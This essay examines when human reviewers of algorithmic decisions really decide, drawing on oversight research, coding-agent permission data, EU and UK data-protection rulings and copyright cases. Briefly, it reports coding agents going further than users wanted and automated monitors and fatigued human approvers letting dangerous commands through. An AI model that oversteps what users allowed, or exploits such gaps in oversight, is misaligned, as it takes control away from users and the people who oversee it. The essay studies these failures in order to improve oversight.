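Whether 20 seconds is long enough to review a decision depends on what the reviewer can do in that time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively, meaning that she reduces risks, if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. It also argues that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is morally responsible and also intends to do the job properly.

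Each of these four conditions can fail while the other three hold, and only some of those failures stop a decision from being the reviewer's own. Sterz and colleagues didn't design the conditions to settle who authored a decision.

### The power to change the outcome

A reviewer has *causal power* if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose she reads every file, stays alert and wants to protect patients, but her refusals go to a mailbox nobody opens, and the denials take effect anyway. She lacks only causal power. Sterz and colleagues call a veto like hers a pseudo-option. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default.

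The power a reviewer needs depends on the job. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough if the reviewer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier.

A reviewer can have a real option to refuse even if refusing has bad consequences for her. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are merely unattractive, such as halting an entire production line for fun. By this standard, a doctor who would lose her bonus for rejecting a recommended denial still has causal power, though the threat of that loss affects whether she will use it.

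People without a real choice may also feel less involved. In an experiment about overseeing a drone that crashed, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings are self-reports, so the participants without a choice may have known just as much. But a reviewer who learns that her refusals change nothing has little reason to keep studying the files.

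If she continues, she can still author the denials she agrees with. She has judged the case for herself, like the medical director whose veto had stopped working without her knowledge. Her refusals are also sincere judgments, but they don't change the outcome.

### Knowing enough to refuse

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about one's decision situation. A doctor who can refuse freely, is awake and cares about her patients may still lack it if her screen shows only two codes. According to Sterz and colleagues, she needs only to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it.

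The reviewer therefore needs evidence that the system did not supply. Suppose a clerk ticks "no pain" on a form by mistake, and the software recommends denying a test. If the reviewer reads only the form, she will probably agree with the software because of the same mistake. A call to the patient would expose it. The better pretrial judges also owed their advantage to facts that the risk score left out.

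It also helps to know how the system tends to fail and for whom. The fracture software, for example, failed with children who had brittle bones. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later, but the Patriot crews of 2003 had no such training.

Time matters for a similar reason. A reviewer with only a few seconds may be unable to take in the facts on her screen. In extreme cases she loses causal power as well, because the chance to refuse passes before she can press the button.

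### Explanations that persuade

Having the system explain its recommendations can give a reviewer more knowledge, but it may also make her defer to the system more. In a Harvard Business School experiment, 228 evaluators screened early-stage innovations. Among those who received AI recommendations, evaluators who also saw a written rationale followed the recommendations more often.

A reviewer who defers more can make better decisions overall, even if she catches fewer errors. Suppose software makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 80 of the right ones and five of the wrong ones, so 85 of her decisions are right. With explanations, she accepts 88 of the right ones and nine of the wrong ones, so 89 of her decisions are right, but the share of wrong recommendations she catches falls from 50% to 10%. An institution that wanted good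 decisions might be pleased with the explanations, but one that relied on her to catch errors should be worried.

A rationale could help the reviewer author a decision if she tests it against the file and finds it sound. But she may mistake a fluent paragraph for proof that somebody has already tested it. As Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke report in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, studies have found that systems that recommend an answer and then justify it can lead people to rely on them too much.

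Holmberg and colleagues describe an alternative system that gives evidence for and against each option without recommending any. The reviewer then has to choose, so her silence can't be mistaken for agreement. Choosing takes longer than clicking "approve", and the system may still leave out evidence she needs.

### Skill that goes unused

A skilled reviewer may get worse at judging cases if software does most of the judging. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this worry to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people to handle failures but takes away the routine work that kept them skilled enough to do so.

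Some of the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

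The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower for the later patients. But the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

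Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre España (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more with or without AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, discusses how the software itself could contribute, because doctors move their eyes less when they have it. But doctors at a Japanese center showed no evidence of deskilling over a longer period, so it is too early to say that AI generally causes it.

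If doctors do lose skill, their veto loses value even if nobody restricts it. A doctor can easily dismiss a mark on a harmless fold of tissue, but she has to spot an adenoma the software missed without help. Budzyń and colleagues measured something close to this ability, but didn't test whether doctors rejected the software's wrong suggestions.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The Polish doctors were already doing so, since 47% of the later examinations took place with the software off. If AI caused the decline, this much unassisted practice did not prevent it. It may still have made the decline smaller, and practice with feedback on what the doctors had missed might have worked better.

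### Control over one's own conduct

A reviewer has *self-control*, as Sterz and colleagues define it, if she can choose any course of action open to her and follow through with it. Suppose a reviewer on her 300th file of the day sees that a recommended denial is wrong and means to refuse it, but clicks "approve" out of habit. She had the power, the facts and the right intentions, but lacked self-control. The approval is hardly her decision, because it contradicts the judgment she had just made.

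When a reviewer's attention lapses, she usually misses the facts too. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander, and telling that person to concentrate would not help much.

Programmers now face a similar problem every day when they use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

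Approving 97% of commands might be correct if nearly all of them were safe, and Anthropic thinks most of them were. To find out how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a seeded error, a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check, a separate AI model that decides whether each command may go ahead.

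| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Adding the testers as a second line of defense would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused just six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed.

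The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default for many customers. Even so, these factors would have to account for much of the low catch rate, 13.6%, before anyone could call the typical user's approvals careful.

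Fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so even fresh testers missed about five in six. Some may not have understood the commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar automated check for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and attributes careless approvals to a lack of expertise, fatigue or both. It doesn't give an approval rate for human users.

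The same people can be much more demanding about other decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan describes what the agent will do, and users tend to have views about that. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions, estimated that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

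A user who rejects a plan, explains what is wrong with it and accepts the revised version has a good claim to have authored part of that plan. If she later approves a command without reading it, and the command deletes a temporary folder, she hasn't authored the deletion. Her approval of the command was more specific, but the plan contains more of her judgment.

Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. Anthropic reported that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet the rate of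 user interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%.

The experienced users were moving from approving each step to interrupting when they objected. This may involve more judgment, even though it seems riskier. A user who watches the work and occasionally stops it has to notice a problem and act, whereas one who approves every step may be clicking out of habit.

### When checking doesn't pay

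Sterz and colleagues note that turning to other tasks can be rational when a system works reliably, so inattention isn't always a failure of self-control. We can work out when it is rational by comparing the benefit of a check with the time and effort it takes.

Let *L* be the loss from an error that nobody catches and *c* the cost of checking one recommendation. The recommendation is wrong with probability *e*, and if it is wrong, the check catches it with probability *d*. On average, then, a check prevents a loss of *e*·*d*·*L*, and it pays if

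*e*·*d*·*L* > *c*

Suppose an uncaught error costs $1,000, a check costs $20 of the reviewer's time, and she catches half of the errors in the recommendations she checks. If the software errs 5% of the time, a check saves $25 on average, which is more than it costs, but at an error rate of 1% it saves only $5. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 4%.

The reviewer needn't have become lazier or less skilled for her checks to stop paying, because the improvement in the software is enough. The true saving at 1% is probably below $5, since people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Over 1,000 recommendations, checking everything would cost $20,000 and prevent at most about $5,000 of losses. (The formula also assumes that she never refuses a right recommendation by mistake. If she does, checking is worth even less.)

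The result depends heavily on how much an uncaught error costs. If it costs $1 million and the other figures stay the same, checking is worth the expense whenever the software errs more than once in 25,000 recommendations. So the same reasoning can justify a quick glance at a small insurance claim but not at a military target.

Who bears the loss also matters. A doctor spends her own time on the check, but the patient suffers if she misses an error. If she gives the patient's loss only a tenth of its weight, a check at the 5% error rate is worth $2.50 to her, so she will skip it even though it would be worthwhile overall.

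She also can't rely on the 1% figure indefinitely if nobody checks. Suppose the insurer updates its software and the error rate rises to 8%. Each check would then save $40, but she would have no reason to start checking until someone discovered the change. A few checks may therefore be worth making for the information they provide, even if each one costs more than it saves.

A reviewer who works all this out and stops reading has authored her policy of relying on the software, but not the individual decisions that follow. The same is true of the physician who defers to a more accurate system.

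### What a refusal costs the reviewer

The last condition, *fitting intentions*, requires the reviewer to intend to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to other interests. A doctor would fail only this condition if she had read the file, knew that a test was justified and could easily refuse the denial, but signed it to protect her monthly score.

Bad intentions can ruin oversight without affecting authorship. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of color highly. He is a terrible overseer, but his overrides express his own judgment, so he authored them.

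Most reviewers with poor intentions probably aren't malicious. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates to interview. If the manager can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who seem less suitable, the duty to invite the best candidates gives the manager a reason not to correct it.

An institution can also weaken a reviewer's intentions by making refusals more trouble than approvals. Time quotas do this, and so do threats to a slow reviewer's career, like those Debby Day described at Cigna. Sterz and colleagues point out that paperwork can have the same effect, because people who must file a report after each override may let an output stand if they don't think they could justify refusing it.

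A short calculation gives an idea of how strong the effect can be. Suppose that approving a wrong recommendation and refusing a right one are equally bad, and that the reviewer gives either mistake a weight of *h*. She thinks there is a probability *p* that the recommendation is wrong, and a refusal costs her personally *k*. She will refuse if

*p*·*h* > (1 − *p*)·*h* + *k*

which simplifies to

*p* > ½ + *k*/(2*h*)

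If refusing is no burden, the reviewer refuses whenever the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. If the burden of refusing, *k*, is a fifth of the burden of a mistake, *h*, she needs to be more than 60% sure that the recommendation is wrong. If *k* is as large as *h*, she won't refuse even when she is certain. Requiring a form for each refusal could therefore end refusals if filling it in bothers her as much as a mistake would. Expected blame has the same effect, and judges may expect more of it when they depart from a recommendation.

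Making refusals free can bias the reviewer toward refusing, because *k* is the cost of refusing minus the cost of approving. If she must write a page to approve but can refuse with a click, *k* is negative. If *k* is minus a fifth of *h*, she will refuse recommendations that she thinks are 60% likely to be right.

The medication alerts that doctors dismiss unread may be one result. Sterz and colleagues also mention people in badly designed jobs who override outputs just to feel needed. The harm from these refusals falls on other people, such as a patient who gets a drug she is allergic to.

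Refusing and approving should ideally take about equal effort, except perhaps when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For example, a command that permanently deletes a company's data might reasonably require a typed confirmation, while a click should be enough to stop it.

### Changing how people review

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen ways to help people oversee AI agents, from enforced breaks to automatic monitoring of how fast someone approves. Four changes to the review itself are worth examining because they bear directly on whether the reviewer has judged the case, though the evidence for them is uneven.

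Having the reviewer judge a case before she sees the AI's recommendation is meant to prevent *anchoring*, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her own towards it. Sterz and colleagues conclude from earlier research that making people think about a case for a while before deciding seems to partly counter the effect, though people then accept the system less readily. Holmberg and colleagues are more doubtful, because the reviewer still has to work backwards from the recommendation to understand an analysis she took no part in, and she may now be anchored to her own answer.

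In the medical studies, the ear doctors and the radiologists who read children's X-rays all judged first and improved after seeing the AI's output. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the output from the start, so we can't tell how much judging first contributed to the improvement.

The extra time is easier to estimate. If a claim takes ten minutes to judge from scratch and four to check against a recommendation, then judging 1,000 claims before seeing the recommendations adds 100 hours. It also gives the institution a record of what the reviewer thought, so it is the most useful of the four changes for establishing authorship.

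**Requiring reasons for approvals as well as refusals** removes the penalty that falls on refusals when only they require a report. The evidence is weaker here. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain themselves may pay more attention, but they present some of the benefits as hypotheses and warn of added stress. One minute of writing per approval would add about 16 hours to 1,000 claims, and many reviewers would soon paste in "agree with recommendation". A more specific question, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind, is harder to answer without reading the file. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking such questions only when the stakes are high, which would also save time.

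The testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, which is a good reason to limit long sessions. If a reviewer's rate fell the same way, a break that fully restored her attention would more than triple it, but she would still miss 83% of the dangerous commands. Lighter caseloads help people who know what to look for but are too tired to see it. They don't supply missing knowledge, and halving each person's caseload means hiring twice as many reviewers or waiting twice as long.

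**Reviewing selected cases only.** *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which would have left them less than 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or making sure that borderline answers were graded fairly.

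Checking can also become worth its cost again if the reviewer sees only selected claims. The software in the earlier example errs on ten of 1,000 claims, and checking them all would cost $20,000. Suppose the insurer can pick out 50 unusual claims that contain five of the errors. Checking those costs $1,000 and saves about $2,500 if the reviewer catches half the errors. She may catch more than half, because one in ten of the claims she sees is now wrong, rather than one in 100.

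Coding agents already work this way on a large scale. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, based on OpenAI's own use of Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted a user under manual approval. An automated check allowed 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three, which is few enough for someone to think about each one.

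The selection itself can go wrong. When Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted, the check let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic warned that the check doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The testers who did so much worse than the check were not reviewing carefully, so their results don't show that it can replace such review.

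Sterz and colleagues describe a kind of selection that leaves more to the reviewer. For each case, the software produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the software decides. If it has several, the reviewer chooses among them. For certain tasks, this has produced more accurate decisions than letting the reviewer choose from every possible answer. When there are several answers, the reviewer has no single recommendation to approve, so she has to make the choice herself. But she can't choose the right answer if the set doesn't include it.

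With any of these methods, the institution has to be honest about the cases it doesn't select. The insurer's reviewer may study her 50 claims closely and author all 50 decisions. Nobody reviews the other 950, so her name shouldn't appear on those letters.

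## How courts and regulators treat a final say that is rarely used

The question of a rarely used veto arises in both data protection and copyright law. Data protection authorities must decide whether a person really took part in a decision that software recommended, because the people affected have extra rights if nobody did. Copyright courts must decide whether having the final say over a film or script makes someone its author, because authors usually own what they make.

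### Token reviewers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

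European data protection authorities anticipated that a company might try to get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "approve". Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that their guidance requires human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A veto gives a person that authority, but it doesn't make them competent or their involvement more than symbolic.

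The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, summed up the guidance in 2019 by saying that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation and should not "routinely" apply it. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO was concerned with reviewers who routinely agree and also can't show that they really assessed the cases. On that reading, a high rate of agreement is a reason to ask for evidence, and the guidance avoids the faults of a quota because it doesn't limit how often a reviewer may agree. Ruth, who reads every claim and overrides 2%, could supply that evidence from her notes, but Tom couldn't, because he refuses claims at random.

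### A score that counted as the decision

The best-known ruling on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). It concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

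The judges rejected that argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The court's main concern was a gap in legal protection. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, the applicant would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

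We therefore learn little from the ruling about how a loan officer reaches her decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, noted that it was less clear that a score could be a decision at all, and that the CJEU had relied on the German court's description to settle the point. Suppose an officer receives 100 applications with low scores and refuses 97. She may have refused them because of the scores, or she may have read the payslips and bank statements and would have refused the same 97 without any score. She draws strongly on the score only in the first case, but the record could look identical in both, as with New York's judges and their assessment.

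An officer who draws strongly on the score might still have thought about each applicant and decided the score was the best evidence available. She could fairly claim to have authored those refusals, and SCHUFA's scoring could still be a decision under Article 22. Lawyers can hold both SCHUFA and the bank to account without settling whose judgment led to the refusals.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

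A case in Amsterdam depended more directly on what reviewers did. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers asked for information about how it had made those decisions. They were entitled to that information only if the decisions were solely automated.

Uber answered that its software only flagged possible fraud. A specialized team then investigated, and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account. The district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. As described, this process was a stronger safeguard than a single reviewer with a veto.

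In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown the team's work in Kraków to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023*, an English summary of the case, reports that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and never heard their side. The judges also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after the first warning before deciding whether to close the account. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

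The judges found that Uber hadn't proved the two employees did anything that mattered, not that the employees had never opened a file. This standard is easier for the drivers to meet, and it is sensible because only Uber could have kept the records. The judges also looked for a conversation with the driver, which is more useful evidence than an override rate. A conversation can bring out facts that the fraud signal lacks, such as a passenger's mistake, so it gives the reviewer a real chance to reach a different answer. Two reviewers who look only at the same signal may simply agree with it.

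In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a much larger penalty on Uber, fining it €824,990,000 for automated deactivations, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The authority found no human intervention at all, so it had no token review to assess. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

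### Britain's two tests

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provision on this took full effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever applies the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation kinds of involvement that do or do not count as meaningful.

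The same section of the Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a person to "accept, reject or influence the decision". A bare veto passes that test even if nobody ever uses it. Parliament evidently distinguished between having the opportunity to refuse and being meaningfully involved, and it chose the stricter standard for banks, employers and the police.

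Failing the stricter test has milder consequences than in the EU. Organizations may now make most significant decisions about people without human involvement, as long as they tell the people affected, who must be able to respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The Act leaves "meaningful" undefined. The ICO has proposed a definition in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

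- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO calls this list non-exhaustive and wants reviewers to apply it every time they make a decision about a person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because some decisions will go unchecked. An insurer whose reviewer studies 50 unusual claims out of 1,000 would therefore have 950 solely automated decisions, however well she handles the 50. (The list overlaps with the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose, though it doesn't mention the reviewer's intentions.)

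*Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's report on recruitment, examines employers that use software to score job applicants. Most of these employers thought the software only supported their managers' decisions, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants. In the report's case study, the software marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red rejections are solely automated, although the manager clicked on each one and could have chosen differently.

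A manager using the same system can therefore be meaningfully involved in hiring one applicant but not in rejecting the next. The applicants who most need someone to notice a mistake are the least likely to have their applications read carefully.

In its draft guidance, the ICO doesn't count the people who design a scoring system as involved in its later decisions, because they did their work long before anyone applied. It treats simple rules differently. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, and a machine turns away the others, a person made that decision and the machine only applied it. The shop's rule settles each case in advance, much as a teacher's answer key does, while an instruction to reward essays that argue well leaves the marker to judge each one.

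All of this may change. The ICO's consultation on the draft closed in May (ICO, 2026), and the law also requires the ICO to prepare a code of good practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026).

### A duty to make refusal possible

Article 14 of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include software for screening job applicants and scoring people's credit. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it, for instance with a stop button, and they should be able to stay aware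 of automation bias.

These duties require companies to make oversight possible. A company could meet them with an excellent screen and a working override button even if the person using them approved everything unread. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum number of refusals or attributes the resulting decision to the overseer.

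Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, such as face recognition on a street camera. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because the second check adds little if the second person only confirms that the first has signed.

Companies don't have to comply with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. An EU amendment postponed the rules to these dates in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

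### The consultant and the soprano

Copyright judges have been considering the final say for longer, because films and scripts often involve one person making suggestions that another has the power to reject.

In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), a consultant on Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X* asked a US federal appeals court to recognise him as a co-author. Jefri Aalmuhammed had rewritten parts of the script, coached actors, and created at least two scenes with new characters. The judges looked at who controlled the work, whether the people involved had shown they intended to be co-authors, and whether the film's appeal depended inseparably on both contributions. They thought control would often matter most. Aalmuhammed could make very helpful recommendations, but Lee didn't have to accept any of them, so Aalmuhammed was not an author.

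The judges in *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* decided only that someone without the final say was not an author, so the case does not establish that having the final say is enough. A reviewer with a veto has the final say over the software's suggestions, as Lee did over Aalmuhammed's, but Lee also directed the film, which involved far more than refusing suggestions. The reviewer is more like a studio executive who watches the finished film and can only release it or shelve it.

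English judges give the final say less weight. *Kogan v Martin* (2019) concerned the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins*. Nicholas Martin wrote the drafts. His former partner Julia Kogan, an opera singer, said she had contributed to the plot, the characters and the musical material. A trial judge held that Martin was the only author, but the Court of Appeal overturned this and ordered a new trial. It said that one person's final say may help to show whether two people collaborated, but isn't conclusive. At the second trial, in 2021, the judge found that Kogan was a joint author with a 20% share.

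The Court of Appeal added that whoever has the final say may deserve credit for the extra work of choosing what goes in. A person earns that credit by comparing versions and deciding between them, so a writer who accepted every suggestion without reading it would have little claim to the credit, even with an absolute right to refuse.

### Choosing an AI's picture

The US Copyright Office took up the same question for AI in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In its view, a user who writes prompts, rejects dozens of results and keeps one has accepted the system's interpretation and has not authored it. The Office rejected the argument that the user adopts the result as their own by selecting it. One of its examples was a prompt for a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system chose the cat's breed, pose and many other details, and gave it a human hand. Trying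 again produces more pictures to choose from without giving the user more control over any of them.

A user can still own some of the result. The Copyright Office accepts that a person may be the author of changes they make to an AI's output, of a creative arrangement of several outputs, or of their own drawing if it remains visible in the output. A radiologist who rewrites two sentences of an AI-generated report is in a similar position.

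Two months later, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, but it left open whether choosing can make someone an author. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the picture's only author. He also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the judges declined to consider this because he had raised it too late. In March 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal.

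We should be careful about applying any of this to decisions, because copyright protects expression, such as words and images, not the ideas or judgments behind it. For example, a clerk may write every word of a letter denying a claim when a doctor made the decision.

The Copyright Office's argument also depends on how much detail the user leaves to the system. A picture has thousands of features that the user didn't ask for, but a recommendation to pay or deny a claim contains a single decision, so a doctor who reads the file and agrees with a denial has decided everything. The argument applies better to a treatment plan with 40 instructions, where a doctor who approves the plan may have thought about only three of them.

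The lack of an author also matters more in practice for a denial of medical care than for a picture. A picture with no human author has no copyright owner in the United States, which does little harm, but a patient who is denied care still needs someone to explain the decision and put it right.

### Rules that reassure too much

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they neither catch enough of an algorithm's errors nor override it for good reasons. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer any objection to its software by pointing to the official who has the final say, so it has less reason to ask whether it should use the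 software at all.

Some experimental evidence fits both criticisms. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at a Swiss university to predict how well other people had done on a math test (*Putting a Human in the Loop*, Oxford Law Blogs). The students could take advice from a statistical model or a person, and they knew that both were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the advice raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one.

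The experiment shows that the power to intervene can make people more comfortable with a system without making them good at correcting it. But the students were predicting test scores, with nobody's benefits or liberty at stake, so the result doesn't show that governments adopt bad software because a human can overrule it.

Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm for a task before adopting it, and to give evidence that the people supervising the algorithm can do what the agency says they will do. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The finding that 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of a coding agent's dangerous commands is an example of the evidence he has in mind, and an agency that got this result could hardly call its reviewers a safeguard.

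His criticism is strongest against policies that require a reviewer and nothing else. The better British judges and regulators might reply that they already ask for more, and the ICO's draft does require training, real influence and records. But the draft doesn't require an organization to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, so a well-trained reviewer who keeps good records could satisfy it and still miss most errors.

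### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working with a complex automated system, such as a reviewer, can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the system and its makers. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The person is often nearest to the accident and may have had little control over it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected. The pilots handled the plane badly, but Elish points out that automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand.

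A 2018 crash in Arizona followed much the same pattern. A self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman crossing the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel and could have braked, but prosecutors said she was watching a television show on her phone. In 2019 prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, although federal investigators criticized how the company had supervised its drivers. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

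A safety driver who watches television on the job is responsible for doing so, as Sam is for forgetting to babysit. Elish is concerned with how much of the blame falls on the driver compared with the people who gave her a job in which her attention was bound to lapse. The Army board that wanted to reprimand the Patriot's tactical director made a similar choice about whom to blame.

### Someone to appeal to

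One reply to Green and Elish is that a named reviewer is useful even if she isn't the author of the decision. A person who has lost a benefit or a job can write to her, demand reasons and ask a court to examine what she did. Nick van Terheyden appealed and got his blood test approved without first having to establish whether the doctor who signed the denial had thought about it.

The reply is right that an appeal doesn't require authorship, but it may not require a named reviewer either. In the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the regulator distinguishes human *involvement* in making a decision from human *intervention* afterwards, when someone asks for a review. An organization can offer intervention without involvement. For example, it could admit that software rejected an applicant and give her a person with the time and authority to reconsider.

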